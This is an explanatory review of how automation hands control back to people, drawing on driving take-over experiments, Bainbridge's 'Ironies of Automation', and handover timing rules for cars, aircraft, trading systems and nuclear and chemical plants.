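# When automation hands back control: what driving research can and cannot teach aviation, trading and industrial control

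## What happens when automation hands control back to a person

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Every automated system has limits. When a sensor fails, or a market moves further than the programmer allowed for, the system can no longer do its job, and designers very often rely on a person to take control. A handover is the transfer of control from the system to that person. The take-over is the person's part in it, which is to notice, understand and act. Handovers happen in cars, aircraft, trading firms and industrial plants. Most of the experiments have studied drivers, but the problem is older than the automated car, and the other fields have their own accidents and remedies.

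### The autopilot, the trading algorithm and the control loop

Pilots enter a height, a heading or a whole route, and the autopilot flies the aircraft to match. Sensors measure the aircraft's position and movement, and a computer moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to correct any difference from what the pilots entered. Airline pilots usually fly the take-off and most landings by hand. In between, they set new targets, talk to air traffic control and watch the instruments. If the computer loses data it needs, the autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to fly by hand, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors.

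A trading algorithm is a program that reads prices as they appear and sends buy and sell orders to an exchange, following rules about what to order, how much and when. One common kind breaks a large purchase into small pieces so that the buying does not push up the price. Another offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the gap between the two prices. Many of these programs act within thousandths of a second, so nobody approves individual orders. Instead, a trader or risk manager sets limits in advance and watches totals, such as how much the firm holds and how fast it is losing money. If those look wrong, the main tool is a kill switch, which immediately stops the algorithm from sending orders and usually cancels those outstanding.

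An industrial control loop holds one quantity, such as the temperature of a tank, at a target value. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with the target and opens or closes a steam valve according to the difference. The sensor then sends the new temperature back to the controller, which completes the loop. A large plant has hundreds of these loops. Operators in a control room change the target values, answer alarms, and can switch a loop to manual and move the valve themselves. Automation rarely covers everything they used to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, notes that normal running and shut-down may be automatic while people still handle start-up and anything abnormal.

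### Handing over, stopping or switching to a backup

Automation that reaches its limit can hand control to a person, switch to a backup such as a second computer or a simpler mode that needs fewer sensors, or stop and leave the process in a safe state. A safe state is one that needs no active control, such as a parked car or a conveyor belt at rest. Designers often combine these options, so that the system first signals a person to take over and stops if nobody does. The system's fallback is whatever it does when no person takes over.

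Bainbridge offers a rough way to choose a response to failure, based on the cost of stopping and the speed of the failure. Where shut-down is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. A person can manage a shut-down if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds and without earlier warning, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant. When failures develop at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them.

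By this reasoning, a system should hand control to a person only when that works better than the alternatives, and for very fast failures it does not. Even in trading, where a program can stop sending orders instantly, stopping leaves the firm holding whatever the program has bought.

### Who starts the transfer, and who ends up in control

Control can pass in either direction between a person and automation, and for different reasons. The most careful classification comes from driving research. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) classifies transfers by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they have to happen. An optional transfer reflects a preference, while a mandatory one happens because a rule requires it or because whoever was in control can't continue. Lu counts every transfer started by the automation as mandatory, because software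 follows decision rules and has no preferences, which leaves six types of transfer.

| Who starts it | Who controls afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Switching off cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Noticing that the automation has failed without a warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | Switching on cruise control |
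| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Giving up control during a medical emergency |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | A request to take over at the system's operating limit |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Emergency braking when the driver fails to react |

Both kinds of transfer also occur outside driving. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot to stay in practice makes an optional transfer, and a plant controller that switches to manual control after losing its sensor makes a mandatory one.

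A transfer from automation to driver is dangerous because the driver did not choose the moment. A party that starts a transfer and ends up in control is usually ready, but one that receives control when the other party starts the transfer may be quite unprepared. Lu therefore holds that whoever gives up control needs to make sure the other can take it. Few systems in any field can do that well. Lu also separates control from monitoring, so a driver who goes back to watching the road without touching the wheel has made a transfer too, though a milder one.

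Two parts of the scheme need care outside driving. The first is the word "mandatory". *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* uses Lu's categories but calls a transfer mandatory if missing it leads to a crash or another safety-critical event. The two definitions can classify the same transfer differently. Some traffic-jam assistants disengage when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for somewhere between 10 and 30 seconds. Lu would call that transfer mandatory because the rule requires it, whether or not there is danger ahead. A designer needs to know both when the rule makes the automation disengage and how serious the consequences are if nobody takes over.

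Silent failure is the other difficulty. Lu counts it as a transfer that the driver starts, because nothing happens until the driver notices. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes the same event as automation handing responsibility back to the driver. This description fits accident reports from other fields better. The person becomes responsible for the process at disengagement, when the automation stops controlling it, whether or not they know this has happened.

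### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's explanation of why a competent person finds it hard to take back a job they used to do all day is more than forty years old and still the standard one. It came out of the response to a serious reactor accident in 1979 at Three Mile Island in the United States. Investigators named operator errors among the causes. According to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why that would make matters worse.

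Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, and they don't know how to automate some tasks. The operator is left with these, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", whether or not people are good at them. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Studies of process operators had found that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. When they take over, they may make the process swing, and then they can't tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Something has already gone wrong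 by this point, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Later researchers have measured how much skill people lose, with mixed results. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have.

After a period of monitoring, even a fully skilled operator lacks a current picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand have predictions and half-made decisions about where it is going, and these take time to form. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act on an alarm immediately has no time to do this and decides with very little information.

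Operators cannot keep their picture of the process current just by paying attention. Bainbridge cites wartime and post-war vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings does not help much either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators cannot check each of the computer's decisions, because the owners installed it to be faster and more exact than an operator. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

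Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies, and it does not measure the size of any of these effects. The step with the best early support is that people detect failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an automatic one. Wickens and Kessel found this in experiments around 1980, which both Strauch and later driving researchers cite. Some evidence points the other way, including some in Bainbridge's paper. In one pair of experiments, people did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed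 them to think. The argument therefore shows that a design that relies on a person to take over at the worst moment must give that person a way to be ready, not that less automation is safer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers now describe a person in the condition Bainbridge identified as "out of the loop". The person has been watching the system instead of controlling it, and has lost track of it or lost the skill to run it. The loop is the control loop of engineering. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which describes leaving the controller out of the loop while a computer directs the planes.

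Researchers have used "out of the loop" loosely ever since, some to mean only that the person's hands are off the controls and others to mean that the person's mind is elsewhere. Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics, carmakers and government researchers, proposed definitions that separate the two. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and on the loop when monitoring without controlling. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring means understanding how the situation is likely to develop, so looking at the road is not enough. The group treats the three states as points on a continuum. By these definitions, a trader watching a profit figure is on the loop at best, and the plant operator copying down numbers is out of the loop.

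### How driving inherited the problem

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and did not discuss cars. Driving researchers took up the argument once cars could steer themselves. Driving is a harder setting in at least one respect, because no driver gets a quarter of an hour to settle in. Merat and Louw point out that engineers traditionally divided work between people and machines in static places such as factory floors, where the user can start and stop a task and a slow transfer does no harm. That is true of a packing line but less true of a reactor that fails in seconds, so driving is not the only field in which time is short.

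The vocabulary of automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The important boundary for handovers is between Levels 2 and 3.

A Level 2 (partial automation) system steers and controls speed at the same time. It can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch for everything else and supervise the system throughout. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road.

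A Level 3 system, or conditional automation, does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driving seat need not supervise and may do something else, but must be ready to respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system has to detect that it is about to leave its permitted conditions, or that it has failed, and make the request early enough for the person to respond properly. Driving researchers have studied this timing more than any other question. The person must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part. At Level 4 the person has no duty to respond, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody does. Some Level 3 cars can also do this in limited circumstances, but the standard does not require it.

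A different part of Bainbridge's argument applies to each level. Level 2 requires the driver to monitor vigilantly, which people do badly. Level 3 doesn't require monitoring, so the driver is expected to have no current picture of the situation when the request comes. The levels describe the role that the designer intended, not what people do. SAE International still classes a driver who reads messages under a Level 2 system as a supervising driver who is neglecting the role. A job description that lists "monitors the system" has the same weakness, which matters to anyone judging a handover in another field.

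Level 3 remains rare on the road, so few drivers have experienced a Level 3 handover outside an experiment. Mercedes-Benz sold the first Level 3 system in the United States. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour, and the company has since paused it (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). Ford plans to offer Level 3 in 2028 (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*, 2026). China granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 in December 2025 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026).

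### Fixed rules and learning systems

Most of the evidence on handovers, in every field, concerns fixed-rule automation, where an engineer specified what the autopilot or control loop should do and when it should hand back control. Evidence on learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, comes mainly from cars and some trading programs. The best-known case is Tesla's assisted driving, which uses AI and handles city streets as well as highways. The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* reports that the driver must still supervise it. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software largely on their own, also hand back control when they stop partway through a task and return it to a person, but research on these handovers is still at an early stage.

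When automation follows fixed rules, engineers can list the conditions that trigger a disengagement and test each one. But a trained system may go wrong in circumstances nobody listed, and keep running without issuing a take-over request. Unless a separate check catches the error, the person takes over only after noticing it, and noticing rare failures is the task Bainbridge thought people were least suited to.

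## What driving experiments have found about take-over

Most driving experiments study a car that detects its own limit and issues a take-over request, which gives the driver more help than a silent failure does. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often reading or playing a game, while the automation drives. The car then sounds the request, typically because a crashed car blocks the lane or the lane markings have run out. Researchers time the response and, in many studies, record how well the volunteer drives afterwards.

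Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles from this literature, looking at how long drivers need to take over, how long the systems give them and how the take-over turns out. They found no consensus on a take-over time that holds for every situation, partly because researchers do not all measure the same interval.

### When the clock stops

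Take-over time is usually defined, following the standards body ISO, as the time from the take-over request to the start of manual driving. According to Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input. Earlier studies had found that drivers get their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in every scenario, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, while deciding what to do with it depends on the traffic.

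Measured take-over time can differ by seconds depending on which of the driver's responses is timed. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers reading a magazine looked back at the road after about 1.4 seconds, on average, but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

Even when take-over time is measured to the driver's first deliberate input, researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as one. In their own simulator experiment, Favaro and colleagues first counted any input at all and got response times of about a thousandth of a second, because the computer was picking up vibration and the small movements of people resting their hands on the wheel. They then plotted each driver's steering and marked by eye where the first sustained turn began. *When Context Dominates*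 (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds of 1 degree of steering and 1% of pedal travel, which would give a shorter time than the usual thresholds for the same behaviour. How each study identified the first input is therefore the first thing to check when comparing published take-over times.

### How long drivers take

The largest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) that pools 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues counted pressing a button as an intervention, as well as steering and braking, so the mean does not measure only deliberate driving.

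Most of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Near the fast end, participants took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. At the slow end, participants given a 60-second countdown took over after about 20 seconds. Those drivers presumably could have acted much sooner but saw no reason to. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it, because take-over time reflects both.

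Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already met a take-over earlier in the experiment. They also took over sooner when the request came by sound or vibration than when it was purely visual or there was no request. Comparing conditions within the same study, correlating results across studies, and combining the two in a statistical model all identified these same factors. Age had no consistent effect.

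Traffic probably matters as well, though here the studies disagree. Liang and colleagues report an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), who gave younger and older drivers a time budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h, with and without a phone conversation. The mean take-over times, in seconds, were:

| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
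|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| 20 or more | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to medium traffic delayed take-over by 0.6 to 1 second in every group, and heavier traffic added little more. A driver with cars alongside has to look for a gap before changing lanes, which would explain the delay. The phone conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds. However, Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which traffic complexity made no difference.

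Azimi and colleagues also found that the hazard affected driving far more than distraction did. They put 38 drivers through two hazards, a pedestrian walking into the road and a crashed car blocking a lane, and tested each with no added task, with a conversation and with a memory test. Drivers took longer to get clear of the pedestrian than of the crashed car, and varied more in how they did it. But the simulator logged the movements of the driver's car only once a second, so the experiment could easily have missed a task effect of a few tenths of a second.

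An average also obscures the slowest drivers, who should concern a designer most. Perception and movement limit how fast a driver can respond, but there is no comparable limit on how slow a response can be, so take-over times are right-skewed, with most near the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. From 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mean is about 12% higher because the slow responses raise it. In one experiment with no emergency, individual times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A time budget equal to the mean would therefore be too short for a substantial share of drivers. Conditions that raised the mean also widened the spread, so difficult situations delay the slowest drivers most. Two of the meta-analysts, Martens and Zhang (2020), point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in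 this distribution, which an average does little to describe.

Take-over times from real roads look shorter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò's group of 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. These times don't show that ordinary drivers take over faster on the road, because they come from test drivers, who are there to watch for failures. At the time, California required companies testing automated cars to report how long the test driver took to assume manual control, but its rules did not specify whether steering, braking or accelerating counted as control.

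### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, mean take-over time was 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7 seconds, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. Gold and colleagues, in an influential 2013 study, measured 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 with 7 seconds. But two other experiments in the review by Liang and colleagues found almost no difference or a slight one in the opposite direction.

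Hurried responses are often worse. A driver with very little time steers or brakes before working out what is going on, and is more likely to over-react. A short take-over time is therefore weak evidence that a handover is safe. Measures of driving quality also have problems. Researchers often use the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time the car was from hitting another vehicle, assuming both kept their speeds. But a driver can keep that number high by braking violently, which is unpleasant for everyone in the car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study with three traffic densities and three tasks, addresses this by scoring reaction time, the drivers' own ratings and objective quality separately.

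Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. When drivers have less time than they need, outcomes are poor and sometimes include collisions. Outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the take-over time and the driver has a chance to look around. After a peak they decline slowly, because a very early request makes the handover inefficient and can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from their reading of the literature without fitting it to measurements, and they call for experiments to establish its shape.

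The evidence that longer time budgets improve take-over is much stronger than the evidence that budgets can become too long. Nine of the tabulated studies compared two or more budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they tried, so those six cannot show where outcomes start to get worse. Wan and Wu tested the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds. They judged 10 seconds acceptable and found that longer budgets brought little further gain in safety but did not reduce it. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

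The curve falls mainly because Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome. They expect safety to stay high. For a designer concerned only with safety, a curve that rises and then levels off may be more useful, although safety could still fall if drivers mistook early requests for false alarms and ignored them. Regulators have separately addressed how much time to allow in practice.

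### From the request to the first input

Take-over time treats everything before the first input as a single delay. Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Interrupted by my car?*, break it up. They start from psychological research on interruptions and treat the car as the thing that interrupts whatever the driver is doing. Their model has ten stages:

1. The driver receives an alert, or looks up unprompted.
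2. They begin to leave their task.
3. They orient themselves to the road and the car.
4. They suspend the task.
5. They physically take control.
6. They drive, or give the car whatever input it needs.
7. They hand control back.
8. They disengage from driving.
9. They find their place in the earlier task.
10. They resume it.

Janssen and colleagues expect drivers to interleave, switching between the task and the road several times before they put the task down, rather than go through these stages in order. Their example is a driver who is writing an email as the car approaches roadworks. Given 30 seconds, the driver glances up, sees there is time, finishes the last two sentences while checking the road, and then takes over smoothly. Given 10 seconds, the driver drops the tablet, misses that two lanes are merging, struggles to stay in lane and narrowly avoids a crash. These scenarios are imagined,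 not experimental results, but they offer a sensible explanation of why drivers given a long countdown look slow. On this account, some of the measured delay is time spent finishing one task properly and preparing for the next.

The form of the warning affects how soon this process starts. In a 2019 experiment that Liang and colleagues include, Yoon and colleagues compared lights, sound and vibration as warnings for drivers who were talking on the phone. Mean take-over time was 2.56 seconds with a visual warning, 2.49 with vibration and 2.32 with sound. Combining any two reduced the mean to between 2.11 and 2.18 seconds. With all three it was 2.22, so the third signal gave no further reduction. Results were similar for drivers watching a video. These gains are small compared with the variation between drivers, whose take-over times had a standard deviation of about a second in most conditions.

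Drivers may also miss a visual warning. Favaro and colleagues used a voice that repeated "Danger! Take back control" together with an icon on a 10-inch screen in the centre of the dashboard. Half of the participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the icon.

### Driving after control returns

The same experiment shows most clearly that a driver can make a prompt first input and then drive badly. Favaro and colleagues had usable results from 36 drivers. The automation disengaged at the entrance to an S-shaped bend, at 55 or 65 miles an hour, and the warning came at the same moment, so the drivers had no time budget. The most common time to the first sustained steering input was around 1.3 seconds, which is quick by the standards of the meta-analysis. But a car at those speeds covers 32 to 37 metres in that time, and this car was going straight while the road turned left.

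Every driver had first steered through an identical bend by hand, as a baseline. The median of the drivers' largest distances from the centre of the lane was 0.54 metres in manual driving and 1.17 metres after the disengagement. The wheels crossed the line at 0.85 metres, and the car left its lane in 69% of cases. The average largest drift was 0.91 metres at 55 miles an hour and 1.99 metres at 65. Yet all but one of the participants described their take-over as successful. Most participants also accelerated instead of slowing down, and about a third of those who accelerated remembered having braked. Asking people how a handover went is therefore a poor way to evaluate it. The researchers call their results preliminary because the sample was small.

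Inattention is only part of the explanation. Holly Russell's team at Stanford University studied the physical side of taking over in an experiment that R&D World reported in *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016). Twenty-two drivers drove a real car through a 15-second test-track course with a straight and a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four rounds, the researchers made the steering much more sensitive to imitate how a car responds at higher speed. They told the drivers in advance and let them try the new steering on the straight.

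Even so, the drivers steered differently from before and visibly wobbled the wheel while correcting. When the researchers restored the original steering, the drivers had to adjust again, and this time turned the wheel too little. Nobody missed the lane change. The researchers attribute the steering errors to motor habits, which adapt only through practice, even when drivers know about a change. The steering ratio changed drastically, from 15:1 to 2:1, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be in an ordinary handover.

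More notice helps with some parts of driving and not others. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 simulator drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice that the automation would stop as a traffic jam cleared. Drivers could not take over early, so their own timing did not affect the result. After 50 seconds' notice, they reached motorway speed sooner and averaged 63.9 miles an hour over the next minute, compared with 60.7 after 5 seconds' notice. Pampel and colleagues take this as a sign of better awareness, which is plausible, although higher speed alone does not show better driving.

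Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing Tetris on a tablet held their lane no worse after taking over than drivers who had not. The undistracted drivers instead took time to settle, up to 25 seconds when given short notice. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept people alert, or that the undistracted drivers had been turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With 16 participants, the result could also be due to chance.

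### Take-overs on real roads

Until recently there was little detailed public data on how ordinary drivers take over in traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to watch the road, and in many cases they took over without being asked. Wang and Zhou removed cases where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

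Take-over time is usually measured from the system's request, so it can't be measured that way when there is no request. Wang and Zhou instead timed the driver's first action relative to the disengagement. In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver acted first and the system switched off afterwards, typically within a tenth of a second, so the driver was causing the disengagement rather than responding to it.

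The danger often kept growing after the driver had control. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Across all the closing cases, the estimated median time until the conflict eased was 2.1 seconds.

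Some of this is simple mechanics. Time to collision is the gap, *s*, divided by the closing speed, *c*. It changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*², where *b* is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the car ahead, so it keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the car ahead keeps its speed, that time starts to rise only when the driver brakes at more than 2.5 metres per second squared, but steady braking at half that rate is just enough to avoid a crash. A falling time to collision therefore does not prove that the driver responded badly, and the moment of disengagement is too early to judge whether a take-over has worked.

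Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then compared the model with how the automation had been driving just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a human driver. This suggests that people notice when automation stops driving as they would, though adding the comparison improved the prediction of take-overs only slightly.

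The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance and logging system, and volunteers contributed many of the drives. People who install such equipment probably know more about automation than most drivers. The recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

### Simulators, expected failures and untrained drivers

Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Favaro and colleagues list one study that timed the same kind of take-over in a simulator, where drivers took 4.56 seconds, and on the road, where they took 3.08. Drivers may be slower when nothing is at stake, but they may also take risks they would avoid in a real car.

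The more serious problem is that participants usually know they might have to take over. Favaro and colleagues told theirs that the automation might disengage. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied silent failures, in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. But they had told their 24 drivers that the system might fail, and it failed in all eight automated trials, so the failure could hardly have been a surprise by the third or fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster once they have done it before in the same experiment, so averages over repeated trials probably make the response to a first failure look faster than it is. None of these experiments tests drivers whose automation has worked without a fault for months.

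The participants were ordinary licence holders with little or no preparation for the task. Favaro and colleagues gave theirs about five minutes of manual driving to get used to the simulator, and Azimi and colleagues gave theirs two minutes. Airline pilots rehearse take-overs, but these participants did not, so the results describe people with almost no practice at the task.

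## Setting the time allowed for a handover

People who take over an aircraft, a trading program or a chemical plant work under different conditions from the volunteers in driving experiments, so designers can't simply reuse handover times from driving research. Six questions help show how similar two handovers are.

### Six questions about a handover

| Question | Car | Airliner | Trading desk | Chemical plant |
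|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | It can stop, but a stopped car on a motorway is a hazard | No, but at height there is often time to think | New orders can stop at once, but the firm still holds what it has bought | Often for minutes, though some reactions run away in seconds |
| Is the task a manual skill or a decision? | Mostly steering and braking | Both | A decision about what to cancel, keep or sell | Mostly diagnosis, then a simple action such as closing a valve |
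| Who receives control, and how well trained are they? | One licence holder, usually with no practice | Two pilots who rehearse failures in a simulator | A trader or risk manager who knows the market but perhaps not the program | Trained operators, often busy with something else |
| Was there warning? | Usually at Level 3, often not at Level 2 | An alarm at disengagement, seldom earlier | A breached limit, often after losses have begun | An alarm, often minutes before the danger |
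| Do the controls still work? | Usually | Usually, but the same fault may affect the instruments | Usually, unless the link to the exchange has failed | Usually, but a valve may have stuck |
| Does the handover itself change the process? | Slightly, if the steering jumps | Yes, if the autopilot was holding the aircraft against an imbalance | Yes, because cancelling orders can leave the firm exposed | Yes, if the valve jumps on the switch to manual |

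The answers can also change within one field. A flight crew has thousands of metres in which to sort out a problem at cruising height, but almost none just above the runway. A designer should therefore answer the questions separately for each kind of handover the system can produce.

*Learning by Deadly Example* (Bigelow, 2021) reports that airline pilots may have considerable time to respond to a take-over request, while a driver on a highway may face an immediate hazard. Pilots also have far more training. Spare time helps only if somebody is watching the right thing. Bigelow recounts the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 near Miami in 1972. A landing-gear light had failed to come on, so the crew levelled off at 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and looked for the fault. They did not realise that something had happened to their altitude until six minutes later, seconds before the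 aircraft hit the ground.

A designer should time different things depending on whether the task is a skill or a decision. A driver's first turn of the wheel is a reasonable sign that the take-over has begun. But a trader can press a kill switch within a second of an alarm and still not know what to do with the shares the program has bought. A person who suspects the instruments are faulty also needs time to find out which of them still work, and experiments in a car that otherwise works do not measure that time.

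### Seconds in cars and aircraft

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that drive on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, and it uses the term "transition demand" for a take-over request. The request must become more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request. The automation keeps driving throughout.

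When the car knows of an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can wait for a response and still stop in time. During a ten-second wait at 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping adds at least 9 seconds and 160 metres. The request therefore has to come at least 19 seconds and 520 metres ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits.

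Drivers don't always get 10 seconds' warning. If the car meets something unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck, it has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than 10 seconds ahead. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

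The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Films and games on the car's own screens switch off when the demand comes. So the 10 seconds apply to a driver who was recently awake, in the seat and facing roughly the right way.

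Aviation rules deal with a more abrupt event, in which the autopilot fails and starts to fly the aircraft off course. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), explains how manufacturers can test whether a pilot would recover in time. The testers introduce a failure and establish when a pilot flying without an outside view would recognise it. The test pilot then waits for a set reaction time before recovering the aircraft by hand.

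For a sudden failure, the guidance normally assumes that the pilot takes at least 1 second to recognise the problem. The reaction time is 3 seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and 1 second on approach or while manoeuvring. Just before landing, for example below 80 feet, the guidance allows for no delay. The FAA's reason for the shorter times is that pilots watch more closely near the ground. That is plausible, but it means the test assumes the shortest delays where the aircraft has the least height to lose. If a pilot on approach is distracted and takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft will drop further than it did in the test.

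Manufacturers also use these tests to set a minimum height for using the autopilot. The tests measure how much height the aircraft loses before the pilot recovers it, and the autopilot must be off while the aircraft still has at least that much height to lose. This approach would work in other fields. If designers know how long people need to respond, they can keep the automation from operating in conditions that leave less time.

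The FAA gives much less guidance on slow failures. If an autopilot gradually rolls the aircraft to one side in cruise, the crew may not notice "for a significant period of time" unless an alert warns them that the bank is too steep, and allowing more time to react does not help if they never recognise the failure. The underlying US rule, in the online federal code eCFR, sets no time in seconds for any failure and refers only to a pilot who begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time".

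### Minutes in nuclear and chemical plants

Nuclear regulators allow far more time. The British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, advises that safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or stop them. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety should not depend on their doing so.

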